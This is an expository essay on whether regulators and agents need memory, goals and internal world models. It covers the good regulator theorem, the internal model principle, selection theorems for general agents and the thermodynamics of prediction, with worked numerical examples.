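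*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* lists autonomy and operation in open environments alongside persistence and goals. It notes that each property already existed in earlier software, such as long-running services and planners that pursue objectives. One of its examples is a Kubernetes operator, a program that helps manage other programs across many computers. The operator compares the system's actual condition with a desired one and applies corrections that a developer wrote in advance, so it has an explicit goal but generates no plans. Other definitions require less. Bent quotes the software company LangChain's definition, which doesn't mention memory and covers any system that uses a language model to decide an application's control flow.

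Hallgren compares what six fields require of their models of agents. The table below shows three of the features:

| Field | Goal-directedness | Memory | Strategic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control theory | necessary | minimal state can be enough | error correction can be enough |
| Evolutionary theory | necessary | minimal memory can be enough | simple reactive rules often enough |
| Developmental biology | necessary | necessary | not always needed |
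| Behavioural economics | necessary | necessary | necessary, in a limited form |
| AI and robotics | necessary | necessary | necessary |
| Cognitive science | necessary | necessary | necessary |

All six fields in Hallgren's table treat goal-directedness as something a model needs in order to predict what researchers already regard as an agent. This doesn't make it a requirement for state, and in control theory a fixed reference value is enough to count as a goal. Hallgren calls the table illustrative and qualifies some of its entries, noting for example that many robots manage without strategic reasoning or much memory.

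A slime mould finding its way through a maze shows how far the fields differ. Hallgren gives a control theorist's model, in which ρᵢ is the density of material in one tube, ρᵢ* is its set point, and ρⱼ is the density in a neighbouring tube:

dρᵢ/dt = α(ρᵢ* − ρᵢ) + β Σⱼ(ρⱼ − ρᵢ)

Suppose α and β are both 0.1, the tube's density is 3, its set point is 5, and its two neighbours have densities of 4 and 2. The first term is 0.2 and the neighbours' effects cancel out, so the density rises at a rate of 0.2. Hallgren says this model needs no explicit memory beyond the current state, but the current density is itself persistent internal state because the next density depends on it. The theorist's equation includes a goal, the set point, but this doesn't establish that the slime mould contains one.

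According to Hallgren, a cognitive scientist would probably deny that the slime mould is an agent and would expect purely reactive behaviour that doesn't integrate information over time. Saigusa's slime moulds count against that prediction, because they slowed down when a cold spell was due even though none came. But a cognitive scientist could accept that the slime mould keeps time and still require represented goals for agency, so the finding doesn't settle whether it is an agent.

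### Can a cell's state be separated from its function?

These theorists set conditions for agency, intention or life, so they can all accept that a latch holds a bit without a goal or a forecast. An enactivist could still object to describing a cell in the same way.

The objection is that an engineer can draw a latch's boundary wherever it is convenient, but a cell produces its own boundary, along with the parts that hold its state. The proteins behind a bacterium's chemotactic memory last only because its metabolism replaces them, and its metabolism continues only if the bacterium gets food. On this view, calling methylation "internal" already assumes a self-maintaining organisation, which has norms, and a description without those norms omits what makes the state belong to the cell.

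This is a good argument about why the state exists and whose state it is, but it's less convincing as a claim about what the state contains. A biochemist can use the methylation level and the current concentration of attractant to predict how often a bacterium will tumble, without mentioning survival. Bacteria also use the same memory to swim towards some chemicals that they can't use as food. Barandiaran and colleagues seem to allow for such cases, because the bacterium in their comparison performs chemotaxis that depends on its metabolism.

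An enactivist might answer that the biochemist has described chemistry, not memory, because only something with a function can misremember. That may be right, and it would be a reason to reserve the word "memory" for living things and other things that maintain themselves. But the standard for misremembering here is the cell's need to survive. The bacterium's methylation level can serve that need even if no variable specifies survival as a target and no part of the cell predicts starvation.

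## Does regulating an environment require a model of it?

A cell survives only while its temperature, acidity and water content stay within limits. A regulator is anything that keeps a quantity within an acceptable range, such as a cell, a thermostat or an airport control tower. This definition doesn't include a model, but Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed to prove that good regulators need one. They concluded that the brain, which regulates its owner's survival, must model its environment. If they meant "model" in the everyday sense, any good regulator would have something close to a forward model.

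### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby consider a system in condition S and a regulator that takes action R. S and R together determine an outcome Z. They call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of Z, which measures how unpredictable the outcome is. Entropy is 0 bits if the outcome is always the same and 1 bit if there are two equally likely outcomes.

Suppose a heater has two settings, and half of all days are cold:

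| Weather | Low setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|
| cold | chilly | comfortable |
| mild | comfortable | stuffy |

A regulator that chooses high on cold days and low on mild ones makes the room comfortable every day, so the entropy is 0.

The proof first shows that under an optimal regulator, the same condition always leads to the same outcome. Suppose a regulator wrongly chooses low on a quarter of cold days. The room is then chilly on 12.5% of all days and comfortable on the rest, and the entropy is 0.54 bits. If the regulator makes this mistake half as often, the entropy falls to 0.34 bits. Shifting probability from a rarer outcome to a more common one always lowers the entropy, so a regulator isn't optimal if such a shift is still possible.

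An optimal regulator might still choose at random between actions that have the same result. For example, it could toss a coin to decide which of two identical heaters to use, though always using the first would work equally well. Once the regulator has settled on one action for each condition, its action is a fixed function of the condition, R = h(S), which is what Conant and Ashby mean by a model.

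They acknowledged that the coin-tossing regulator is just as successful and isn't a model in this sense, but called such regulators "unnecessarily complex". The "every" in their title is therefore too strong. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, adds that a regulator without randomness isn't always simpler to build, since removing noise can take extra work.

The larger problem is that a "model" has to contain very little. Thobani imagines a golf green that slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole at any putter angle. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then an optimal regulator, and its angle is a function of the hole's position because a constant is a function of any variable. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* points out that a regulator that merely copies its input would also count as a model, and that the proof assumes the regulator has perfect information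 about the system's condition. A regulator with that information may need only a rule for each condition, as in the table above, and a reactive system can follow such rules without storing or predicting anything.

Low entropy doesn't guarantee good regulation. If a faulty heater keeps a room at exactly 5 degrees all winter, the room's temperature has an entropy of 0.

### A stored variable that cancels a disturbance

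Conant and Ashby considered regulators that respond only to errors inferior, because correcting errors can never remove all variation, whereas responding to the cause of a disturbance can. In their example, a centre in a cow's brain makes its muscles and liver generate more heat when its blood cools. This reflex can't act until the blood has cooled, but the cow's skin also detects cold air, so its body starts to warm up before its blood temperature falls.

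An error must indeed occur before a regulator can correct it. However, a regulator with one stored variable can eventually reduce the error from a constant disturbance to exactly zero. Let y be a room's temperature, u the heater's output and d the warmth from a constant source, such as a computer that is always on. The temperature changes at the rate

y' = −y + u + d,

where −y is the loss of heat to the outside, which is at 0 degrees.

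A reactive controller could set its output in proportion to the present error, u = k(20 − y). The room then settles at (20k + d)/(k + 1), which for d = 2 is 18.2 degrees when k is 9 and 19.82 degrees when k is 99. The room stays below 20 because the heater would turn off if the error disappeared.

An integral controller instead stores a variable z that adds up past errors, and uses it as the output:

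- z' = r − y
- u = z

If the target r is 20, the stored variable z stops changing only when y = 20, and the temperature stops changing only when z = y − d. So z settles at 18 when d is 2 and at 15 when d is 5. If d suddenly rises from 2 to 5, the room warms to about 21.6 degrees before z falls far enough to cool it, then returns to 20 after some smaller swings.

Someone who knows the equations can calculate the disturbance as 20 − z, even though no sensor measures it. The stored variable z now encodes the disturbance, but the controller hasn't forecast anything, because the next change in z depends only on the present temperature and the target r. The encoding also depends on the heater. If the heater delivered only half of what z specified, z would settle at 36 for a disturbance of 2, and the room would still reach 20. The controller has persistent state and an explicit goal, since the owner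 can change r, but it has no forward model.

Control theorists nevertheless say that the controller contains an internal model. Wonham (2018) states several forms of this internal model principle in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*. According to the principle, a controller that regulates perfectly must, under certain conditions, reproduce the dynamics of the signals it deals with. A constant disturbance obeys the rule d' = 0. When the error is zero, the stored variable obeys the same rule, z' = 0, and this shared rule is the "model".

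Sontag's *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* describes the principle as requiring a part of the system that could generate every signal the system adapts to. An integrator can generate any constant but not a steady rise, so if the disturbance increases by 0.5 per unit of time, the room in the example will settle at 20.5 degrees instead of 20. To cancel a disturbance that rises and falls once a day, a controller needs an oscillator with the same period. Sontag suggests that the body's daily clocks may be internal models of day and night in this sense, but such clocks are still not forward models.

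The principle needs extra conditions because some systems regulate without any such part. Sontag's example is a system whose output is always zero, so it adapts to every signal without generating any of them. Sontag therefore proves the result only for systems that meet some technical conditions and whose output reacts to sudden changes in the input.

The bacterium's methylation level is a biological counterpart of z. *Universal structures for adaptation in biochemical reaction networks* describes the corresponding signal in systems that adapt perfectly as a "memory trace" of the conditions they have encountered. But the integrator isn't always easy for a biologist to find. *Symmetry invariance for adapting biological systems* (2010) gives an example of a perfectly adapting system whose equations take the form of integral feedback only after a change of variables.

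### A spring, a rock and two clocks

Wonham also proves a version of the principle that applies far beyond heaters and differential equations. In this version, a controller has an internal model if, once regulation is perfect, its states follow a rule of their own and correspond one-to-one with the states of the environment. Thobani argues that this definition is too easy to satisfy.

One of Thobani's counterexamples is the suspension spring on a bicycle. Each height of the ground under the wheel has a matching spring length. With suitable definitions and terrain that eventually levels off, the spring satisfies the principle's conditions. But all its information about the ground comes from the ground under the wheel at that moment, so a rider couldn't use the spring to predict the terrain ahead.

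A stricter definition could require the controller to keep matching the environment without being affected by it. Thobani replies with the example of a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock far up the beach, and if it is low, it drags the rock to the seabed. No later wave moves the rock. The rock is also radioactive, so its decay shows how much time has passed. Its location and decay are together enough to work out the height of every later wave. For example, if the rock is on the beach after an even number of waves, the next wave will be high. Grouped this way, the rock's states match the waves one-to-one, but the rock doesn't use this match for anything.

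*Seven ways to improve the internal model principle* makes a related point with two accurate clocks in different towns. Each clock models the other by this definition, but moving the hands of one doesn't change the other. We would expect an agent's model of the world to change when the world does.

Thobani proposes that a genuine model must make predictions that some agent can use to guide its behaviour. The integral controller comes closer to meeting this criterion than the rock does, because a change in the disturbance changes z, and z controls the heater. z works as a useful estimate of the disturbance, but it is much less than a forward model because it can't be used to compare what would happen at different heater settings.

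### Ascribing beliefs to a heater

Virgo and colleagues took another approach to defending the claim that every good regulator has a model. Their theorem needs few assumptions and covers regulators that can't observe everything around them, but the model it describes is part of an observer's interpretation of the regulator.

A simple heater shows how regulation works. At each step, the room warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. The heater then senses the new temperature. It switches off at 21 degrees, switches on at 19, and otherwise stays as it is.

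An observer first chooses a **good set**, the combinations of heater state and temperature that count as success. If the observer wants the room to stay between 19 and 21 degrees, the good set has six members, because the heater can be on or off at each of three temperatures.

The observer next looks for a **regulating set**. This is a non-empty part of the good set that is forward-closed, which means that a system that starts inside it never leaves. Here it has four members:

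| Heater | Temperature | Next temperature | Next heater state |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | 19 | 20 | on |
| on | 20 | 21 | off |
| off | 21 | 20 | off |
| off | 20 | 19 | on |

Regulation fails from the other two members of the good set. If the room starts at 19 degrees with the heater off, it cools to 18 and then keeps getting colder, because this heater switches on only at exactly 19. If the room starts at 21 with the heater on, it keeps getting hotter. The heater is still a good regulator by this definition, which requires only that regulation succeed from some starting points.

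The **belief map** assigns to each heater state the temperatures that occur with it in the regulating set. The observer interprets "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21. The **normative map** does the same with the good set, so it gives the temperatures at which the ascribed goal is satisfied, which are 19, 20 and 21 for both heater states.

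The ascribed beliefs have to change sensibly as evidence arrives. Suppose the heater is on and "believes" the room is at 19 or 20. One step of heating will bring the room to 20 or 21. If the sensor then reads 21, the heater switches off, and its new belief, "20 or 21", includes the truth. If the sensor reads 20, the heater stays on and its belief is again "19 or 20". A person would now know the temperature is exactly 20, but Virgo and colleagues allow beliefs to lose information as long as they don't exclude anything the evidence leaves possible.

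Their theorem is an equivalence. A system is a good regulator with a given good set and regulating set if and only if the corresponding maps describe an agent whose beliefs update consistently and always imply that its goal is satisfied. At least one of its states must also have a belief that some real situation could make true. The proof matches the two descriptions part by part:

- The regulating set is forward-closed exactly when the beliefs update consistently.
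- It is non-empty exactly when some state has a satisfiable belief.
- It lies inside the good set exactly when every belief lies within the corresponding norm.

The result is correct and very general, but we learn little from it about what is inside the heater. The heater stores one bit. The observer works out that heating will bring the room to 20 or 21, using a rule for the room's temperature that the heater doesn't contain.

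The observer also supplies the goal. A plumber who cares only about frozen pipes could count every temperature above zero as good. The same regulating set would still work, so the plumber could ascribe a different goal to the heater but the same beliefs, without any physical change to it. Virgo and colleagues state that the ascribed norms and beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the system.

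The good set can also describe the regulator's own condition. For Conant and Ashby's cow, an observer might count only a healthy range of blood temperatures as good. Under the theorem, the cow would still have beliefs about its surroundings, because those beliefs consist of the outside conditions compatible with its continued success.

### From a doorstop to a detective

Virgo and colleagues use a doorstop to show how trivial an ascribed model can be. A doorstop regulates a door by keeping it open. It has only one state, so it has no persistent internal state in any useful sense. The theorem still allows an observer to ascribe an unchanging belief to it, roughly that the door is in one of the conditions from which it will stay open. The ascribed model might include the hinges and every possible gust of wind, but none of that detail affects the doorstop's state.

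The theorem also allows an observer to ascribe to a regulator a model of any environment in which it could succeed. If someone moved the doorstop to another door, the observer could ascribe to it a model of that door instead. Regulation therefore doesn't require persistent state, let alone an internal model of the environment.

Detectives, by contrast, question witnesses, rule out suspects and decide where to look next based on what they have found. Virgo and colleagues expect the beliefs ascribed to a detective to reflect real knowledge, because those beliefs change in detail with the evidence and affect what the detective does.

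Many simple artificial agents fall between the doorstop and the detective. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described imaginary vehicles whose sensors control their motors directly, and Balkenius's smell-following vehicle works in much the same way. An observer could interpret a faster right wheel as a belief that the smell is on the left. But this belief would last only as long as the sensor readings differed, since the vehicle keeps no record of where the smell was.

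Randall Beer's evolved agents keep internal state from one moment to the next. In one well-known simulation, he evolved neural networks over many generations to control an agent that had to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. The successful agent moved from side to side under the object before catching it or moving away. Beer explained this behaviour by how the network's activity, the agent's movements and its sensor readings affected one another over time, without assuming an inner model of the object.

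These agents are consistent with Virgo and colleagues' theorem, which allows an observer to ascribe a model to each of them. However, they count against Conant and Ashby's claim that designers must make a model, because an engineer can wire up a vehicle or evolve a network without first modeling the environment. An evolved network might still contain predictive information, but its success at regulation doesn't show whether it does.

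### Regulation as compression

Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, defines both regulation and models in terms of compression. The complexity of a record is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints it. Without a heater, a room's temperature might follow the weather, and its record might take a long program to print. The heater above produces 19, 20, 21, 20 over and over, which a short program can print. Ruffini calls a regulator good if the record is simpler with it than without it.

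The difference between the two complexities is the gap, Δ. A regulator contains a model of its world, in Ruffini's sense, if a description of the regulator makes the shortest description of the world shorter. The number of bits saved is their shared information, M. For any particular pair of world W and regulator R that could have produced the observed record x, Ruffini proves that

P(W, R given x) ≤ C × 2^(M − Δ),

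where C is a constant and the probabilities start from a preference for shorter programs. With a gap of 20 bits and 15 bits of shared information, the bound is C/32. With no shared information, it is about C divided by a million.

Ruffini concludes that a regulator that shares little information with its world becomes exponentially less likely as the gap grows, but the bound on individual pairs doesn't seem to establish this. Suppose it takes 20 bits to describe the gusts acting on a door, so there are about a million possible patterns. A doorstop needn't share any information with the gusts to produce the same record, "open, open, open", under every pattern. Each pair of one pattern and the doorstop may have a probability of only about one in a million, but there are about a million such pairs, and together they could be quite likely.

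Even where the shared information is large, it needn't be in the regulator's persistent state, because Ruffini measures the information in the regulator's whole program, including fixed parts such as a heater's thresholds. The definition also doesn't require the regulator to copy how the world changes or predict the results of its actions.

### When a regulator has to store a belief

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* adds conditions under which a regulator must store a model. The regulator receives some information, keeps a summary of it, and only later learns which decision it has to make. It must make the best decision it can while storing as little information as possible.

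Suppose a courier inspects a parcel and estimates either a 60% or a 90% chance that it contains glass. If the only later decision is whether to carry the parcel upright, which makes sense above 50%, the courier can store the same note, "probably glass", in both cases. But if the courier might also have to decide whether to buy insurance, which is worthwhile only above 80%, the note must distinguish 60% from 90%.

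If the range of possible decisions is wide enough, every difference in probability matters to at least one of them. The smallest adequate summary then corresponds exactly to the probabilities of the system's possible conditions, which makes it a belief state. This is a much richer model than a doorstop needs, and the regulator has to store it because the information may be needed for any of those decisions. Theorems about agents given many goals also rely on a variety of tasks, but they are meant to show that an agent has information about what its actions will do. The courier's note, by contrast, only needs to record how likely the parcel is to contain glass.

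## When does pressure to perform make internal state predictive?

The courier had to record exact probabilities only because many different decisions might depend on them. Something similar may be true of any agent that does well at many tasks. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) proves that any agent performing well on certain tasks must contain a world model, an approximation of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another. A proof that good performance requires a certain inner structure is called a selection theorem. The paper is a reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent agent could respond to what it senses without learning a representation of the world.

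### Either-or goals

The theorem applies to an environment with finitely many states, where the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other. P is the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state, and these probabilities never change.

A goal requires the agent to reach a state or take an action now, on the next step or eventually. Goals can form a sequence, whose depth, n, is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also include alternatives, as when Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault.

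The agent receives its goal as an input. It has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would succeed at a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.1 succeeds at least 72% of the time.

The proof uses alternatives to turn the agent's choices into a measurement. Imagine a robot in front of a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes. A researcher gives it a choice. It can press a red button and then open the door at most k times in ten pushes, or press a blue button and then open it more than k times in ten pushes. The robot has to commit itself with its first action, and the better button depends on k:

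| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | blue |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | blue |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | red |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | red |

The best possible robot switches from blue to red at k = 7. A researcher who sees only which button it presses can divide 7 by 10 and recover the 0.7. A robot with a δ of 0.1 has to switch at the same point, because pressing the wrong button at 6 or 7 would reduce its chance of success by more than a tenth. With a δ of 0.5, either button would be good enough at both 6 and 7. The robot could then switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the researcher's estimate could be 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8.

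Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, since the button is one sub-goal and each push adds two, one for making the attempt and one for its result. In general, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this gives:

| Goal depth n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 11 | 0.24 |
| 101 | 0.07 |

The first of these is useless, because no estimate between 0 and 1 can be further than 0.5 from the truth. But for any failure rate below 1, the bound approaches zero as the depth grows. So an agent that often fails at very long goals must still encode accurate probabilities, as long as its chance of success stays above some fixed fraction of the best possible.

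The agent can still be ignorant of rare events. If P is 0.01, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.015, which is larger than P, so the agent could treat a one-in-a-hundred event as impossible.

The proof doesn't require the agent to be good at every goal. About n either-or goals are enough for each transition, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that these goals can be simpler. A researcher could offer the robot a choice between opening the door several times in a row and failing to open it on a single try, where P is the probability that a try succeeds. If the best possible robot prefers three openings to one failure, but one failure to four openings, then P³ is at least 1 − P and P⁴ is at most 1 − P, so P is between 0.68 and 0.72.

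### How demanding is the assumption?

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained ten agents on each of several amounts of random movement, from 500 to 10,000 steps. The average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.171 for the least-trained agents, with goals of depth 10, to 0.031 for the most-trained agents, with goals of depth 200 or more. Longer goals didn't make up for poor training, as the least-trained agents' error was still 0.155 at depth 600.

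The agents failed completely at some goals at every level of training, so they didn't meet the theorem's condition. The method still worked because they did well on average. But the agents were built to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiment shows that an outsider can recover a model from an agent's choices when the agent has one. It isn't evidence that agents built without a model acquire one.

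Complete failure at some goals may be hard to avoid. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider agents that choose each action from the present state and the goal alone. They prove that if such an agent is less than optimal, then for any failure rate below 1, there is a goal deep enough that the agent fails more often than that. Small weaknesses multiply across sub-goals, so an agent that is 99% as likely as the best possible agent to complete each of 100 sub-goals has only 37% of the best agent's chance of completing them all.

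Lu and colleagues therefore assess transitions one at a time. An online shopping agent may depend on a few critical steps, such as logging in and submitting the checkout form, and it can succeed with a completely wrong model of pages it never needs. Their error bound for a single transition shrinks faster with depth than the bound above, but only to a minimum set by the failure rate, which is about 0.03 for P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1. Their procedure also checks the agent's choices against the true probability, so it suits test environments where that probability is already known.

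### Agents that look one step ahead

The bound is undefined at n = 1 because it divides by zero. To find out whether this was a weakness of the proof or a fact about agents, Richens and colleagues studied myopic agents, which are competent only at goals settled by the immediate result of their next action. They prove that even an optimal myopic agent's choices put no limit on any transition probability, except that it lies between 0 and 1.

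To act optimally, an agent needs to know only which action is best. Suppose a lift has two levers, each of which raises it with probability P. Pulling the left lever is optimal whether P is 0.99 or 0.01, because the right lever would do no better. An observer who sees the agent pull the left lever therefore can't tell which value P has. The proof extends this to an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every policy is then optimal, so any policy is compatible with any value of P.

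A myopic agent's choices contain some information about its environment. If an optimal agent pulls the left lever to raise the lift, that lever is at least as likely to work as the right one. The agent therefore encodes a ranking of its actions for each result it might have to bring about. This ranking is enough to choose the next action, but not to calculate how likely a series of actions is to succeed.

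A myopic agent can still need memory. In the theorem, the agent can see everything relevant. But suppose the levers swap functions whenever a bell rings, and nothing in the lift shows how often it has rung. To pull the right lever next, the agent has to remember whether the number of rings was odd or even. It might keep this state for years, even though none of its goals extends beyond its next action.

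Neither theorem covers agents that are competent only at goals like "eventually reach the roof." This goal has a depth of one, but it isn't myopic because it may take many actions.

### Random choices and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent never chooses at random and can see the state of its environment. Cifuentes drops both assumptions.

Random choice makes it harder to recover the probabilities from an agent's behaviour. The chances of "at most k" and "more than k" add up to 1, so a robot that tosses a coin to choose between the buttons succeeds half the time. Since the best possible robot can't do better than always succeed, the coin-tosser's failure rate is at most one half, even though its choices give no information about the probabilities. Cifuentes proves that when the failure rate is below one half, the probabilities can still be recovered, but with a larger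 error. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and a depth of 201, the error bound is about 0.08, compared with 0.05 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

The result also holds when the agent can't see which state it is in, even if every state looks the same. Cifuentes calls this "somewhat counterintuitive" and attributes it to the choice of goals. The goals refer to the real state of the environment, even when the agent can't see it, and have no deadline. A robot in complete darkness can press a button and then move at random, because it will eventually reach the door and push it often enough. Only the first choice requires any knowledge, and the robot may achieve its goal without finding out.

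Other goals wouldn't test this knowledge. If a goal specified what the agent observes, and every state produced the same observation, nothing the agent did could affect its success, so an agent could be optimal without knowing anything about its environment. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for slowness might make the original result false, because wandering at random would no longer be the best way to reach the door.

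Neither version of the theorem requires the agent to keep track of where it is. The door's 70% never changes, so the robot can store that figure in its fixed parameters, and after pressing a button it only needs to remember that it has done so. These results are about what an agent's policy encodes, and they don't show that its persistent state has to be predictive.

### What an agent has to remember

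Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves several selection theorems, including one about memory. They all begin with a bet between two options. Let u₁ and u₂ be the options' chances of success, and let w be the probability that the agent chooses the worse one. Its regret, δ, is the fraction of the best possible chance of success that it loses:

δ = w × |u₁ − u₂| / max(u₁, u₂).

If the chances are 0.8 and 0.2, the fraction on the right is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. A regret of 0.03 then means the agent chooses wrongly 0.03/0.75 = 4% of the time. If the chances are 0.51 and 0.49, the agent could choose wrongly 77% of the time with the same regret. Low regret therefore shows that an agent can pick the better option when that option is clearly better, but not when the two are nearly equal.

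Nayebi requires low regret only on average over a set of bets and allows the agent to choose at random. Each bet is about whether certain observations will follow a given series of actions. The set has to include some bets where the observations are clearly likely and some where they are clearly unlikely. Otherwise, an agent in a desert could have low regret by always betting against rain.

The theorem about memory compares two histories that end with the same observation but favour opposite bets. Suppose a passenger at a station has heard one of two announcements. The train comes to platform 1 with probability 0.8 after the first announcement and 0.2 after the second. The station now looks the same either way. If the passenger's memory is also the same, they must bet on platform 1 with the same probability, q, in both cases. They bet on the less likely platform with probability 1 − q after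 the first announcement and q after the second, which averages one half for any q. Their average regret is therefore 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, and a passenger with lower average regret must have a memory that differs between the two announcements.

With a wider mixture of histories and bets, the agent can merge some histories and still do well on average. If its average regret is 0.03, at most 8% of cases can involve two merged histories and a bet that separates them at least this clearly.

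This theorem applies directly to persistent internal state, unlike those about transition probabilities, because the same present input has to produce different responses after different histories. But the state only has to differ between those histories. The passenger could store one bit for the announcement and attach a bet to each value without working out a forecast, much as the agent in the T-maze attached a turn to each sign.

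Nayebi also proves that yes-or-no bets can't generally reveal the probabilities behind them. A passenger should bet on platform 1 whether its chance is 60% or 90%. Offering a choice between that bet and a lottery with a known chance of winning can distinguish the two. Given ten lotteries with chances of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, a passenger who puts platform 1 at 70% will prefer betting on it to seven of the lotteries, which gives an estimate of 7/10. With K lotteries and an average regret of δ, the average squared error of this estimate is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries and a regret of 0.01, the bound is 0.0225, which corresponds to a typical error of at most 0.15.

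The lotteries help explain the result about myopic agents. Such a bet can be about the next observation, so it can end as quickly as any myopic goal. The agent's choices still reveal a probability that the myopic goals did not, so a long horizon isn't essential for revealing it. The long goals in Richens and colleagues' proof repeat one transition many times, so its exact probability affects some of the agent's choices. Comparing the transition with a range of lotteries has the same effect in one step.

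Nayebi then extends the memory theorem to environments that change between regimes. For example, a ferry might run on a summer or winter timetable from a pier that looks the same all year. If "a boat will come within ten minutes" is a good bet in one season and a bad one in the other, an agent with low regret must retain information that distinguishes the seasons. It can ignore a change of regime that never reverses a clear bet.

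Nayebi compares such variables to emotions and bodily drives, which influence many decisions at once, but says the comparison is about their function, not what anyone feels. Even the functional comparison goes further than the proof. A note that reads "summer" would meet the proof's requirements, but it wouldn't specify a target and needn't affect the agent's attention or learning as a mood might.

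### The energy cost of useless memory

Physics provides a different kind of pressure. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, study a system at a constant temperature that responds to a randomly changing signal, as a molecule in a cell might. They define its memory, I_mem, as the information its state has about the signal's present value, and its predictive power, I_pred, as the information it has about the next value. They call the difference "useless nostalgia" and prove that, on average,

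work wasted when the signal changes = kT × (I_mem − I_pred).

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature, and information is measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). Over a whole process, the total nostalgia sets a minimum for the total energy wasted.

Suppose the signal is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the system records its present value perfectly, so its memory is one bit. If a coin toss decides every new value, the record has no information about the next one, and the system wastes 0.69 kT per step. If the signal keeps its present value 90% of the time, the record has 0.53 bits of information about the next value, and the system wastes about 0.33 kT per step on the remaining 0.47 bits. If the signal never changes, the system wastes no energy.

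This result allows memory without prediction. The system that records coin tosses works, but it wastes a little energy. By Still and colleagues' figures, a cell gets about 20 kT from one molecule of its fuel, ATP, so each wasted bit loses around 3.5% of that energy. This loss could matter to the molecular machines they mention that come close to 100% efficiency, but it is unlikely to matter to an ordinary computer chip, which uses far more energy for each operation.

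A system can also avoid nostalgia by remembering less, and a system with no memory has none. Efficiency therefore favours predictive memory only if the system needs memory for some other reason. Still and colleagues argue that many biological functions need memory because they require the system's state to correspond to its environment. Ueltzhöffer (2020), in *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation*, adds a further condition: a self-organising system is under pressure to be predictive if it has to be highly efficient to collect enough energy to maintain itself. This condition presumably excludes a candle flame with plenty of wax.

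The proof assumes that the system doesn't affect the signal, so it doesn't directly cover a swimming bacterium, which changes the concentrations it meets by moving. It also requires prediction only in the sense of a correlation between the system's present state and the signal's next value. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) cites work in which networks trained under energetic pressure developed a predictive organisation, but points out that thermodynamics doesn't by itself determine which distinctions are relevant.

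### Where the goals come from

The theorems about transition probabilities can't show that capable agents must have goals, because they assume that the agents have them. The robot follows a goal-conditioned policy, so it has an explicit goal as long as someone supplies one. The theorems don't cover what it would do without one. Nayebi's agents also receive each bet from outside.

These theorems assume that an agent succeeds at a varied set of tasks, not that it has memory. A latch has no such range of goals, so the theorems imply nothing about what its bit must contain. The thermodynamic result does start from memory, but it implies prediction only with the added assumption of maximal efficiency.

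### Encoding a model and using one

Richens and colleagues say they prove that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. For example, an insurance clerk might quote flood premiums from a printed list. If the insurer sets each premium in proportion to the risk, anyone who knows the rate can calculate each street's flood risk from the list. But the clerk only looks up the street and reads out the premium, without estimating the risk.

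A policy could work the same way. The robot could store the number 7 for the door and press the red button whenever k is 7 or more. This number encodes the door's 70%, but the robot doesn't need a forward model. The environment in the experiment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. An agent with a number for each would hold enough information for someone to simulate the whole environment, but the agent might only look up one number at a time.

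One reply is that a general agent couldn't store an answer for every goal, because, according to Cifuentes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth and would soon exceed any memory. It would take less memory to store the transition probabilities and work out an answer when each goal arrives, which would be planning. An agent that is both general and short of storage is therefore more likely to use a model. But this argument about saving memory is not part of the proofs, which put no limit on storage. The goals in the proofs are also simple enough for an agent to handle with a short list of numbers.

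Even an agent that used the transition probabilities might not know what would have happened if it had acted differently. Nayebi proves this with a pair of environments that amount to two lamps, each with two buttons. Each lamp comes on half the time, whichever button the agent presses. In the first lamp, a hidden coin toss decides whether it comes on, and the choice of button doesn't matter. In the second, the hidden coin toss decides which button works. If the agent presses one button and the lamp comes on, the other button would also have worked on the first lamp, but not on the second. An agent could be optimal at every goal in the proof without knowing which lamp it had.

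Researchers would have to alter a model's forecasts to find out whether an agent consults it, as in the test of the driver and the navigator. The procedure with the buttons can't do this because it doesn't access the agent's internals. Finding predictive information inside the agent isn't enough either. Kim lists treating such a finding, or accurate prediction of video, as evidence of planning as a common mistake.

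## Do networks trained without a planner come to plan?

Researchers have altered the forecasts inside several trained networks to see whether the networks' behaviour changes to match. The most detailed work concerns a small network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid. Its designers gave it persistent internal state but no planner.

### A network that pushes boxes

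Each level has an 8-by-8 playing area, four boxes and four targets. The player pushes a box one square by moving into it. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the level unsolvable.

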